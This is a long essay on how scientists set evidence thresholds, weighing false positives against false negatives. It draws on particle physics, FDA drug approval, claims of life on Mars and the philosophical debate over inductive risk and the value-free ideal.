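Many scientists test claims without stating a prior or the cost of being wrong. In the method of the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, a researcher first chooses a false positive rate, which is how often she is willing to accept a claim when it is false. She then looks for the test with the lowest false negative rate. With the same data, a stricter test misses more true claims, so choosing the rate means judging which error is worse. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, note that Neyman and Pearson made this trade-off explicit, whereas Ronald Fisher had presented the 5 percent level as convenient.

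Signal detection theory, which medical researchers use to set cutoffs for diagnostic tests, describes the same trade-off in terms of scores. Suppose an instrument gives every rock a score. Lifeless rocks average 0 and rocks that once held life average 2, but each group has a standard deviation of 1, so their scores overlap. A cutoff of 1 catches 84 percent of the rocks that once held life and gives a false alarm for 16 percent of the lifeless ones. Raising the cutoff to 2.5 reduces false alarms to about 1 percent but catches only 31 percent of the rocks that once held life. Kaivanto and Steel use similar scores for healthy and sick patients.

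The best cutoff is the score at which the likelihood ratio equals the cost ratio multiplied by the odds against the claim, which is the product in the table above. For a product of 891, the cutoff for these rocks would be about 4.4. The instrument would almost never give a false alarm, but it would recognize fewer than one in a hundred of the rocks that had held life. If a better instrument separated the two averages by 6 instead of 2, the best cutoff would be about 4.1, and the instrument would recognize 97 percent of those rocks. When a strict threshold produces too many false negatives, the remedy may be a better instrument rather than a lower threshold.

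Tuberculosis testing shows how much the base rate matters when costs stay the same. Kaivanto and Steel use a 1971 estimate that a missed case is 400 times as bad as a false alarm, and apply it to a rather weak test in three places. The best cutoff for the United States, where they put prevalence at 5 people in 10,000, gives a false alarm for less than 2 percent of healthy people. The best cutoff for Romania, with about 12 cases in 10,000, gives one for about 10 percent, and the best cutoff for Lusaka province in Zambia, with 87 in 10,000, gives one for 78 percent. The low American rate doesn't imply that American doctors worry less about missing tuberculosis, because the calculation assumes the same costs in all three places.

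A false positive rate of 5 percent means that scientists will accept 5 percent of the false claims they test. The chance that an accepted claim is false also depends on how many of the tested claims are true. Suppose scientists test 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true, and their test detects 80 percent of the true ones. They will accept 80 true claims and 45 of the 900 false ones, so 36 percent of the accepted claims will be false. If only 10 of the 1,000 were true, about 86 percent of the accepted claims would be false. Draft guidance from the U.S. drug regulator, the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), makes the same distinction between frequentist and Bayesian meanings of a false positive.

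Learning only that a claim passed a 5 percent test gives a likelihood ratio of at most 20, far short of 891, because a true claim passes at most 100 percent of the time and a false one passes 5 percent of the time.

Kaivanto and Steel also run the calculation backwards to find what would make 5 percent the best rate. With scores 2 apart, the cost ratio multiplied by the odds against the claim must be 3.63. So 5 percent could be about right in a field where half of the tested claims are true and a false positive is three to four times as bad as a false negative. If six out of seven claims are false and a false positive is twice as bad, the product is 12, and 5 percent is too lenient. Kaivanto and Steel don't suggest that anyone chose 5 percent for these reasons. Miller and Ulrich (2019), in *The quest for an optimal alpha*, likewise argue that researchers must specify the characteristics of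 their field to make a principled choice of rate.

### Five sigma in particle physics

Particle physicists usually reserve the word "discovery" for results that reach five sigma, or five standard deviations from the average of a bell curve. *Higgs in a box* (2022) explains that random fluctuations alone would produce a signal this strong only about once in 3.5 million tries, and warns that this is not the probability that the signal is a fluctuation.

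Grosso and colleagues trace the five-sigma rule to a 1968 survey by the physicist Rosenfeld. Physicists then searched for new particles by looking for bumps in graphs, and Rosenfeld estimated that they were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance produces a four-sigma bump about once in 32,000 tries, so several would appear every year even if there were no new particles. A five-sigma bump would appear by chance about once in 35 years. Physicists were also poor at judging bumps by eye. One program hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated ones that contained no particle. The first person to use it picked out two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed his own.

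The number of places to look is part of the reason for the strict discovery threshold. Grosso and colleagues also argue that a false discovery is exceptionally harmful, because other physicists reorganize their theories and experiments around a particle that does not exist. Physicists at the same laboratory ask for only 95 percent confidence to rule a particle out, because if they are wrong, they or someone else can find the particle later with more data.

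Rosenfeld advised experimenters who saw a bump below about five sigma to wait and repeat the experiment. Physicists did much the same with the Higgs boson. Most of them would have bet on its existence well before there was direct evidence, according to *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013), but they did not announce a discovery until the signal was strong enough. In 2012 one of the two teams reported 5.9 sigma, or 5.1 after correcting for all the masses at which a bump could have appeared.

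Using five sigma for everything is hard to defend. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) says the standard has sensible historical roots but objects to using one level for all claims. In *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, Lyons (2013) suggests setting the threshold by how surprising a result would be, how much impact it would have, how many places physicists searched and how large the systematic errors might be. He offers example thresholds to provoke discussion, from three sigma for a way of producing top quarks that theory already predicted to more than eight for faster-than-light neutrinos. Surprise corresponds to a low prior, and impact depends at least partly on the cost of being wrong, so Lyons is asking physicists to state the prior and the cost instead of leaving them implicit in a single threshold.

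Lyons also shows that a result can pass the five-sigma test and still be evidence against a discovery. Suppose a detector should record 10 events on average if there is no new particle and 100 if there is one, and it records 31. A count that high would almost never occur by chance without a new particle, so the result is above five sigma. But a count of 31 is even less likely if the particle exists. The likelihood ratio favors no new particle by more than 100 million to one, and the likeliest explanation may be something neither hypothesis includes.

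Astrobiologists can't simply borrow the five-sigma rule, mainly because it protects against random fluctuations and works less well against systematic errors, which affect every measurement in the same way. If physicists have underestimated their systematic errors by half, a five-sigma result that depends on them is only 2.5 sigma, and chance would produce it about 20,000 times more often than they thought. On Mars, the main worry is that a lifeless process makes leopard spots. Perseverance could measure the iron in a spot to any number of sigma without showing whether microbes put it there.

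### Drug approval, disease by disease

Drug regulators can approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does, and either error can harm patients. The FDA normally expects a trial to have a false positive rate of no more than 2.5 percent, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated the rate that would minimize the expected harm to patients.

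They assumed that each drug had a 50 percent chance of working. A drug that didn't work would still have side effects, so they set the cost of approving one at 0.07 per patient, based on national data about harm from medical treatment. They used the severity of the disease, calculated from deaths and years lived with disability, as the cost of rejecting a drug that worked. They also included a cost of delay, because each extra patient in a trial postpones an effective drug for everyone else.

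| Disease | Severity | Best false positive rate | Approve if the probability that the drug works exceeds about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 9% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 13% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 28% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 41% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 58% |

The last column applies the threshold formula to their costs. For pancreatic cancer, the threshold is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.71), or about 9 percent. A patient who will probably die soon has little to lose from a drug that doesn't work, so it makes sense to approve one even if it probably won't work. The cost of delay also makes the best trial smaller, with 1,027 patients per group compared with 2,414 for prostate cancer.

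The best false positive rate can be low even when false positives are not much worse than false negatives. In the prostate cancer example, approving a useless drug is only slightly worse than rejecting a good one, and the threshold is a moderate 58 percent. The best false positive rate is still only 1.2 percent, because the trial is large enough to separate good drugs from useless ones without missing many good ones.

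Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) give thresholds of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer in the published version of the study, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* They conclude that the standard 2.5 percent is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer.

The exact rates are less reliable than the general pattern. For breast cancer, the 2015 calculation gives 1.35 percent. UCLA Anderson Review's *A Tool to Make FDA Drug Approval Practices Transparent* describes a model by Bravo, Corcoran and Long that gives 4.6 percent, partly because it accounts for how long a useless drug stays on the market and how many other drugs are in development. A 2017 study that Lo coauthored gives 17.6 percent. The highest of these recommendations is about 13 times the lowest, although all three come from weighing the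 harm of one kind of error against the harm of the other. The prior also matters, because the likelihood ratio needed for approval would be nine times as high if only one candidate drug in ten worked, instead of one in two.

The FDA draft keeps 2.5 percent as the usual false-positive rate for conventional trials. For Bayesian trials, it would allow criteria that minimize expected loss, including the harm from approving an ineffective drug or failing to approve an effective one.

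### What mistakes about Mars would cost

The cost ratio of 99 is only an illustration, because nobody has estimated the costs of being wrong about a claim of life on Mars as carefully as Montazerhodjat and Lo did for drugs. But we can say what those costs would consist of.

A false positive would probably end in a retracted announcement. Scientists who had built on the claim would lose years of work, and the public might be slower to believe a later, true one. The greater harm could be to future missions, because space agencies that thought the question was settled might design instruments to study organisms that had never existed. Missions to Mars can cost billions of dollars and take many years to plan, so this mistake would be hard to reverse.

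The main harm of a false negative is that a discovery is missed for decades. If Steven Benner is right that Viking probably detected life on Mars, biologists have gone half a century without studying that life.

Whether a false positive is much worse than a false negative depends on what happens when scientists withhold acceptance. If they keep looking, a false negative only delays the discovery, and it is reasonable to treat a false positive as much worse. If governments take "not established" to mean "not there" and stop paying for missions, the difference should be smaller. If a false positive is 9 times as bad as a false negative instead of 99 times, the threshold falls only from 99 to 90 percent, but the likelihood ratio needed from a 10 percent prior falls from 891 to 81. People who think they nearly agree about the threshold may therefore disagree by a factor of 11 about how much evidence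 to require.

The costs also differ from person to person. Magnus's example is Barry Marshall, who suspected in the early 1980s that bacteria caused stomach ulcers. His research funding was running out, and without a breakthrough he would have had to go into private practice. He had more to gain from being right than his colleagues did, and he found the claim more promising on the same equivocal evidence. He then swallowed the bacteria and became ill, which helped settle the matter. Magnus thinks that both Marshall and his more cautious colleagues could have been behaving responsibly. Some philosophers deny that social costs should have any influence on scientific thresholds (including Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025, in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*).

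### Acting on a very small probability

One person can reasonably use different thresholds of evidence for past life on Mars in different decisions, because the consequences of being wrong differ. When Perseverance's team chose which rocks to drill, a bad choice would waste one sample tube, while passing over the right rock might lose the best evidence on the planet. If the second mistake were nine times as bad as the first, the team should drill any rock with more than a 10 percent chance of containing traces of life.

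Precautions against contamination require much less evidence. Spacecraft can carry microbes from Earth to Mars, where they might harm any living organisms, spoil the traces of extinct ones, or lead a later mission to report Martian life by mistake. A returned sample could also carry a Martian organism to Earth. If it were harmful and escaped, the damage might be enormous and permanent, while a needless quarantine would cost money and slow research.

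Suppose that releasing a harmful organism would be a million times worse than quarantining a harmless rock. By the same formula, a space agency should quarantine a Mars sample if the probability that it contains such an organism is above about one in a million. An official might put the probability that Mars once had life at 0.6, the chance that some of it survives in the sample at one in a thousand, and the chance that the survivors could do harm on Earth at one in a hundred. Multiplying these gives 6 in a million, which is enough for a quarantine. The same official should keep the claim that Mars once had life out of a textbook whose threshold is 99 percent, even though she thinks that claim is 100,000 times more probable than a harmful organism in the sample.

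These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If the chance of harm were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the probability would fall to 6 in 10 billion, and a quarantine would no longer be worth its cost. Nobody can measure such small probabilities directly, and anyone can justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster. Officials who set a quarantine rule should therefore state the probability and the harm they are assuming, so that biologists can challenge either.

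## Should scientists weigh the costs of error, or only report probabilities?

A space official who sets a quarantine rule has to weigh the costs of error, because she must either quarantine the samples or not. The scientist who advises her could report only how probable it is that a sample contains something harmful, and leave the costs to the official.

Many scientists and philosophers have favored this division of labor as part of the "value-free ideal". Under this ideal, scientists may use moral and social values to choose what to study and to decide which experiments are permissible, but not to judge what the evidence supports.

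### Rudner's argument

The philosopher Richard Rudner attacked the ideal in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). ("Qua scientist" means in her capacity as a scientist.) He thought the usual objections to it were weak. Scientists have biases and choose problems they care about, but a defender can reply that biases are faults to be minimized and that choosing a problem comes before the scientific work. Rudner wanted to show that the work itself requires value judgments. His argument has three premises:

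1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, "in the typically ethical sense".

If all three are true, scientists make ethical judgments as part of their job. Using examples from quality control, Rudner argued that we should demand much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's physicists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that probability was high enough.

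Rudner was analyzing what acceptance involves, and he left the study of how scientists actually behave to psychologists and sociologists. The fact that most scientists use a conventional 5 percent level without thinking about ethics therefore does not refute his argument. They still take a particular risk of error, and Rudner thought that making such decisions unconsciously left part of the scientific method "scientifically out of control".

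Carl Hempel, who introduced the term "inductive risk" in 1965, agreed with much of this. He held that we cannot call a rule for accepting hypotheses adequate until we have said how good or bad it would be to accept or reject a hypothesis, correctly or mistakenly. But he held that value judgments can neither support a hypothesis nor count against it (Douglas 2000, *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*).

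### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956) rejected the first premise. In *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses*, he argued that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, and that people who have to act can then combine those probabilities with what they stand to lose by being wrong.

His main reason is that one hypothesis can matter to many decisions. One example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A mistake would be much worse if doctors gave the vaccine to children than if a laboratory gave it to animals. Suppose that using a contaminated batch is 999 times as bad as discarding a clean one for the doctors, and 9 times as bad for the laboratory. By the threshold formula, the doctors should require a probability of 99.9 percent that the batch is clean, and the laboratory 90 percent. If the probability is 95 percent, the laboratory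 should use the batch and the doctors should not. A scientist who reported only whether she accepted the hypothesis would therefore mislead one of them, but both could use the 95 percent figure to decide.

If the consequences of being wrong depend on who uses a claim, there is no single correct threshold for accepting it. This is true of the claim that Mars once had life, which matters to people choosing rocks to drill, writing quarantine rules and writing textbooks.

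There is also a political reason to report only probabilities. Dressel's *Inductive risk* describes the worry that scientists who build their own values into a finding restrict other people's choices without their consent. A scientist who dreaded vaccine accidents and therefore reported that the batch had failed would be making the laboratory's decision for it.

But scientists can't do research with probabilities alone. A geologist who interprets a Martian rock relies on the calibration of her instruments, the chemistry of iron and much else. If her conclusion depended on 20 independent background claims, each 99 percent probable, the chance that all of them were true would be only 82 percent. She could in principle include all 20 uncertainties in every calculation, but in practice she treats most of these claims as settled, so she does accept hypotheses. Jeffrey's advice works best for claims,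 such as past life on Mars, that are still in dispute and that other people will use for different purposes.

### Is a stated probability an accepted hypothesis?

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.95 has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 0.95. To accept it, she must also judge that the evidence for it is strong enough. If she says that the figure of 0.95 is itself only probable, she has accepted a third hypothesis, and so on.

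Jeffrey denied that assigning a probability to a hypothesis is the same as accepting a hypothesis about its probability. He seems to be right about personal belief. The astrobiologist can be 60 percent confident that Mars had life without first establishing any fact about her confidence. She can also account for doubts about that number by averaging. If she thinks a fuller analysis would be equally likely to give 0.5 or 0.7, her probability is the average, 0.6. If she also doubts that the two are equally likely, she can average again. However many times she does this, she ends up with one number, which is all she needs to place a bet.

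A published probability is different because other people act on it. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, points out that scientists can choose among models and methods that give different probabilities. The philosopher Henschen, who defended Jeffrey in 2021, replied that in practice the regress ends after a few steps. Uygun Tunç and Tunç agree, arguing that researchers in a well-run study can put fairly precise limits on the remaining random error. Brown answers that scientists who stop checking have not reached certainty, and that someone must still judge whether the remaining error could do harm.

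Brown is right about that, but a wrong probability usually does less harm than a mistaken verdict. If a team reports a probability of 0.55 when it should have reported 0.60, the mistake affects only people whose thresholds lie between those numbers. If the team had instead announced that Mars once had life, it would have misled everyone whose threshold was above 0.60.

Very small probabilities are an exception. In the quarantine example, changing one assumption lowered the chance of a harmful organism from 6 in a million to 6 in 10 billion, enough to reverse the decision. A scientist who picks one of two defensible models in such a case has practically made the official's decision, so she should report both results.

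### Levi's reply

Isaac Levi, in papers published in 1960 and 1962, kept Rudner's first premise and attacked the third. He agreed that scientists accept hypotheses, but denied that accepting one as true is the same as deciding to act on it for some practical purpose. Rudner's argument works only if the two are the same. Uygun Tunç and Tunç, who side with Levi, give examples of people acting on a hypothesis without accepting it as true. Engineers routinely use Newton's mechanics although they know it is strictly false. Governments sometimes act on weak evidence because waiting could be dangerous, but scientists don't then treat the evidence as stronger.

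Levi thought that a scientist deciding what to believe can aim at the truth alone. She still has to choose a false positive rate, but he regarded this as a choice about how cautious to be in seeking the truth, which doesn't require her to compare practical harms. If the evidence falls short, she suspends judgment, which isn't a mistake even though she may miss a truth.

However, aiming for truth doesn't determine how cautious she should be. Someone who cared only about avoiding false beliefs would accept nothing, and someone who cared only about having true ones would accept everything. Anyone in between has to decide how many missed truths are worth one avoided mistake. Hempel suggested that when no particular action follows from a hypothesis, scientists could decide this by considering the goals of science, which he described as an "increasingly reliable, extensive, and theoretically systematized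 body of knowledge". Planetary scientists could base their threshold for acceptance on the research that each kind of mistake would waste or delay, and ignore budgets and embarrassment.

Norton (2021), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, defends a similar position by distinguishing two senses of "scientist". In the narrow sense, a scientist investigates nature and reports what the evidence supports. When she advises a government about a bomb test or endorses a way of making a drug, she acts as a member of society, and she needs ethics only in that role. Norton adds that such occasions are uncommon. No one could have expected Niels Bohr to demand more evidence for his 1913 model of the atom because quantum theory would later help people build nuclear weapons.

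The example of Bohr is convincing because nobody could have foreseen the weapons. The distinction is harder to apply when the consequences are foreseeable. A referee who votes to publish a discovery of Martian life is both reporting on the evidence and influencing the next decade of space missions. Scientific and social costs are also hard to separate, since a mission to study nonexistent microbes would waste years of research and billions of dollars of public money.

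Henschen thinks scientists may weigh "pragmatic" considerations, such as technical goals, but not benefits to particular people or groups. Brown makes the related objection that pragmatic considerations are themselves value judgments. That seems correct, so Levi's reply doesn't free scientists from valuing outcomes, but it does show that those outcomes can be scientific.

### Three readings of the same rat livers

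Rudner and his early critics focused on the final step, when a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Douglas argued that scientists also risk error earlier, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Officials who see only the final probability don't know about these choices, so they can't weigh the consequences of getting them wrong.

Her main case concerns dioxins, which are toxic pollutants. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they had given rats dioxin for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the results for female rats' livers. Pathologists examined the same microscope slides at least three times. The first reading appeared in the original study. Robert Squire made the second in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and seven pathologists made the third in 1990 at the request of the paper industry.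 Douglas gives the number of rats that each reading found to have liver tumors:

| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram of body weight) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

At the dose of 10 nanograms, the count of rats with tumors was three times as high in 1980 as in 1990, though both counts came from the same experiment. The seven pathologists in 1990 used a newer classification system that was supposed to make such judgments clearer, but they still disagreed and settled the disputed slides by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their reading.

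Douglas argues that a pathologist who is unsure about a slide in a dioxin study should consider the consequences of each possible mistake. If she counts every borderline growth as harmless, she will probably make dioxin look safer than it is, and the public may suffer. If she counts them all as cancerous, industry may pay for unnecessary regulation.

Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would normally prevent such considerations from affecting the comparison, because a strict or lenient pathologist would treat dosed and undosed rats alike. Douglas accepts that this is a good safeguard, but it couldn't work fully here because the livers of rats given the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning. Pathologists could therefore recognize these livers, which also had most of the borderline growths.

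The case shows that classification can greatly change a result, but not that anyone's values caused the change, since the classification system had changed too. The main finding was the same in all three readings, which showed significantly more tumors at 10 and 100 nanograms than in undosed rats and no significant increase at 1 nanogram. At 10 nanograms, the increase over undosed rats was about 30 percentage points in 1978 and 16 in 1990. But the ratio was higher in 1990, when tumors were nearly eight times as common in these rats as in undosed ones, compared with about four times in 1978. The ratio rose because the strict readers removed a larger share of the tumors from the undosed group than from the 10-nanogram group.

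Interpreting the results also left room for judgment. The lack of an increase at 1 nanogram could mean that low doses are harmless, or that the study was too small to detect the harm. If that dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, there would be about a 60 percent chance that it affected none of the 50 rats. A larger study would help, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

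### Classifying a Martian mineral

Scientists interpreting a Martian rock face similar choices. Hurowitz and colleagues had only indirect evidence for greigite, the iron sulfide on which the Cheyava Falls case mostly depends. A scientist then has to decide whether an unclear measurement counts as greigite.

Suppose, using invented figures, that life leaves greigite in 80 percent of such spots and lifeless chemistry leaves it in 10 percent. The rover gets an ambiguous reading, which 90 percent of greigite samples and 30 percent of samples of similar minerals produce. A geologist's prior for past life is 10 percent. If she records the mineral as greigite and reasons from that, her probability rises to 47 percent. If she records it as something else, her probability falls to 2 percent. But if she leaves the mineral's identity open and reasons from the reading itself, her probability rises to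 19 percent.

Only the last method uses the evidence correctly, and it doesn't require her to decide whether a false alarm would be worse than a missed discovery. Jeffrey's advice can therefore apply to choices made during research. The pathologists could have reported a probability of cancer for each slide, or two totals, one that includes every borderline growth and one that includes none.

To use this method, someone has to find out how often the instrument gives that reading for each mineral, probably by testing a copy of it on known samples. Ten yes-or-no choices can also be combined in 1,024 ways, and no team will publish that many versions of its analysis. Brown argues that such choices are too numerous and complex for scientists to pass them all on to decision-makers. He adds that the choices can have consequences of their own, which a single final probability doesn't capture. For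 example, a team that wrongly recorded greigite might use up a sample tube on the wrong rock long before any journal considered a claim of life.

Scientists therefore can't avoid every judgment about how serious an error would be, but they can reserve a full analysis for the few choices that would change the answer. For Cheyava Falls, the choice about the greigite is clearly one of them.

### How much should scientists hedge?

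Henschen also argued that if scientists accept hypotheses at all, they should do so only hypothetically, by stating a hypothesis's probability and explaining which costs of error would justify relying on it. An astrobiologist who gives past life on Mars a probability of 0.6 could write that readers should treat it as settled only if wrongly accepting it would be less than 1.5 times as bad as wrongly failing to accept it. Readers could then decide for themselves how bad each error would be.

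Brown objects that hedged statements are safer but less informative, so a scientist has to decide how much certainty to give up for usefulness. He cites Kevin Elliott's principle that scientists shouldn't avoid responsibility by withholding a judgment that decision-makers need. This is a fair warning about reports with too many qualifications, but it applies less to a report that gives one clear probability and lists what it depends on, since that is usually more informative than a verdict alone.

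### Are value-free thresholds arbitrary?

Critics of the value-free ideal often say that purely scientific thresholds are arbitrary. The pursuit of truth seems to provide no reason to choose a 5 percent false positive rate over 4 percent, so they conclude that social values must set the threshold.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, reply that this is an ordinary problem with thresholds. Nobody can say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, but there are still heaps. Social values don't remove the problem. In an earlier draft, they imagine researchers testing whether a drug causes breast cancer who raise the false positive rate from 5 to 9 percent out of concern for women's health. A result at 8.99 percent would then count as evidence of harm and one at 9.01 percent would not, and concern for women's health can't explain the difference.

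They would judge a threshold by how reliable it makes scientists' conclusions in the long run. A field should choose a threshold that balances discoveries and errors well, given its usual sample sizes and how many of the hypotheses it tests are true. Different fields can then have different thresholds for scientific reasons. Within a field, a shared threshold lets scientists compare results. If one hypothesis had to pass a 1 percent test and another only a 5 percent test, calling them equally well supported would be misleading.

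Their point about vagueness is correct, but long-run reliability alone can't determine how to balance the two kinds of error. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, a 5 percent test accepted 80 true ones and 45 false ones. Suppose a 1 percent test would accept 60 true ones and 9 false ones. The stricter test raises the share of accepted claims that are true from 64 to 87 percent, but it misses 20 more true claims. It is the better choice only if accepting a false claim is more than about 0.56 times as bad as missing a true one. Scientists have to judge how bad one error is relative to the other. They can base that judgment on scientific aims, as Hempel suggested, so Uygun Tunç and Tunç have a good answer to anyone who says that it can only come from social values.

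Long-run reliability is also harder to apply to Mars. Particle physicists test enough hypotheses to learn how often a given standard fails, but there have been only a few claims of life on Mars. The long run would have to include claims from the rest of astrobiology or from other sciences, and people could disagree about which ones to count.

### Costs are not evidence

Uygun Tunç and Tunç raise a more serious worry about social values. If a scientist may lower the threshold for evidence because of what is at stake, she might lower it until her favorite claim passes. They cite psychologists who showed that, with lax enough standards, data can seem to support the claim that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" makes people younger.

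Douglas tries to prevent this by distinguishing two roles for values. In a direct role, a value serves as a reason to believe a claim, and she rules that out for judgments about what is true. In an indirect role, a value helps determine how much evidence to demand. She agrees with Hempel that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" is a bad argument in science as elsewhere. Uygun Tunç and Tunç answer that a low enough evidence threshold would have the same effect as wishful thinking, and that only a scientific standard could determine how low is too low.

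One possible limit on weighing the consequences of error is a scientific minimum for evidence. Hoyningen-Huene argues in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk* that value judgments about inductive risk don't threaten objectivity, because they don't lower the thresholds that science sets for it. On this view, fear of a disastrous error could justify demanding more evidence than the minimum, but impatience for a discovery could not justify demanding less. A regulator could still approve a drug for a deadly cancer when it has a small chance of working, because letting patients use it doesn't require anyone to accept that it works.

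Another safeguard is to publish the probability along with the verdict. If a journal accepted that Mars once had life and gave the probability as 0.7, readers who required 0.99 would know to keep the question open, which they couldn't tell from the verdict alone.

Brown reports a near consensus among philosophers who study values in science that the value-free ideal is untenable. He treats the ideal as all or nothing, so anyone who lets the risk of social harm affect even one scientific threshold has rejected it. Dressel reaches the more qualified conclusion that a perfect scientist who reasons by Bayes' rule would not have to use moral or social values, at least not in a way that refutes the ideal. But such a scientist sometimes should, and could do so without wishful thinking.

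Rudner's defenders and critics can all accept that the harm a mistake would do doesn't make past life on Mars any more or less probable. Norton, who thinks Rudner was wrong about scientists, notes that Rudner himself didn't think values affect the strength of the evidence. The possible harm can still affect when a scientist should accept the claim that Mars had life, and how much effort she should put into checking it.

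If a scientist adjusts a probability out of caution, the possible harm is counted twice. Suppose she estimates the chance that a Mars sample contains a harmful organism, then reports ten times that number to be safe. The official who receives her report has already allowed for the danger by setting the quarantine threshold at one in a million. The official will now quarantine samples to which the scientist actually gave a probability of only one in ten million, a threshold neither of them chose.

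## Why should a scientific community demand more than a reasonable person does?

An astrobiologist who thinks past life on Mars is 60 percent probable can act on that estimate by choosing a research topic or making a bet, and if she is wrong, she bears most of the loss. If her discipline accepts the claim, people who have never looked at the evidence start to rely on the claim too. Scientists and philosophers have therefore offered several reasons, of varying strength, why a discipline should demand more evidence than its individual members do. Some of these reasons justify a different standard rather than a higher one.

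### Claims that other people build on

Scientists use accepted claims as premises. Hoyningen-Huene gives the example of the researchers who deciphered the genetic code. They designed their experiments on the assumption that genes are made of DNA, and most of those experiments would have failed if that had been false.

Small doubts add up when a project needs many premises. With 20 independent premises, each 99 percent probable, as in the earlier example of the geologist, the chance that all of them are true is about 82 percent. At 95 percent each, it is only 36 percent. Suppose the researchers gain as much if every premise is true as they lose if any is false. The project is then worth starting if its chance of success is above 50 percent, which requires each premise to be more than about 96.6 percent probable. With the same stakes, a bet on a single claim is worth making at 51 percent. Reusing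 claims as premises therefore raises the threshold for accepting them, even for people who think false positives and false negatives are equally bad.

A larger audience doesn't by itself change how probable a claim should be before a discipline accepts it. When thousands of people share a discipline's conclusions, both the harm from accepting a false claim and the benefit from accepting a true one grow, and the threshold depends only on the ratio between them.

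The arithmetic also assumes the premises are independent. If all 20 depend on the calibration of one instrument, they will tend to be true or false together, and the chance that all are true could be as high as 95 percent. Scientists can also find a false premise when their experiments fail. This safeguard works well in a laboratory where an experiment takes a few weeks, but poorly for a Mars mission that takes a decade or more to plan and fly.

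A person who reasons from 20 premises of her own faces the same problem, but she can remember which ones are shaky. A student who takes them from a textbook can't tell from the text which are certain and which are only probable.

### Readers who cannot check the work

Even specialists often can't judge how reliable a paper is. The average American astronomy paper had 3.1 authors around 1990 and 13.8 in 2010 (Wilholt 2015, *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness*). Many teams are spread across several institutions and break up when the study ends, so readers can't judge them by their record.

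Readers could manage if they knew how reliable each method was, but no single number measures that. Wilholt imagines giving everyone in Germany a rapid HIV test. About 40,000 of 80 million people have the virus. The test would find nearly all of them but would also wrongly report the virus in 239,880 healthy people, so it would be right 99.70 percent of the time. A fake test that told everyone they were healthy would be right 99.95 percent of the time, even though it would miss every infection. Wilholt therefore separates the reliability of positive results, the reliability of negative results, and the number of definite results a method produces for a given effort, which he calls its power. Scientists usually can't improve one without making another worse. Like Rudner, he concludes that the right balance depends on how good or bad the possible outcomes would be.

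If every scientist chose her own balance between false positives and false negatives, readers would have to guess each author's values. With shared standards, such as the 5 percent level, they don't have to. Researchers must work as though they agreed with the values behind a standard, even if they don't. Wilholt regards such standards as partly conventions. Following the same standard matters more than which standard it is if people are to rely on one another's results.

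This argument supports a fixed standard but not a high one. If every journal accepted claims at 60 percent and everybody knew it, readers would know how far to trust a published claim. *The Limits of Conventional Justification* (Ohnesorge, 2020) adds that a standard justified only by the need to coordinate should be provisional, because a whole field can settle on a bad one. Scientists should revise it when they learn how well it works.

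Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, denies that scientists have to trust one another at all. Ty Cobb, who has the best career batting average in baseball, got a hit in only 36.6% of his at-bats, so his manager could not assume he would get one on any given attempt. The manager could still rely on him, because he was able to hit and was trying to. Scientists can similarly use a colleague's report without assuming there are good reasons behind it. Machery is right that this is possible, but a manager knows the player's average, while readers have no such figure for a team that has worked together only once. A shared standard partly makes up for that.

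The philosopher Stephen John argues that scientists who address the public need a high standard because their listeners would lose different amounts if misled. A scientist who advises one official can adjust her standard to that official's needs, but she can't do this for everyone at once. If she tells the public only what she can establish beyond reasonable doubt, even the most cautious listeners can rely on her. Suppose three readers need probabilities of 60, 90 and 99 percent before they act. All three can use a claim that the discipline has accepted at 99 percent, but only the first can use one accepted at 60 percent.

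This arrangement disadvantages the first reader, because she never hears about claims that are between 60 and 99 percent likely. Ohnesorge reports an example from John's own work. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change made no prediction about the melting of the West Antarctic ice in its fourth report because it had excluded a study that had not yet passed peer review, though someone planning sea walls might have wanted to hear about that study.

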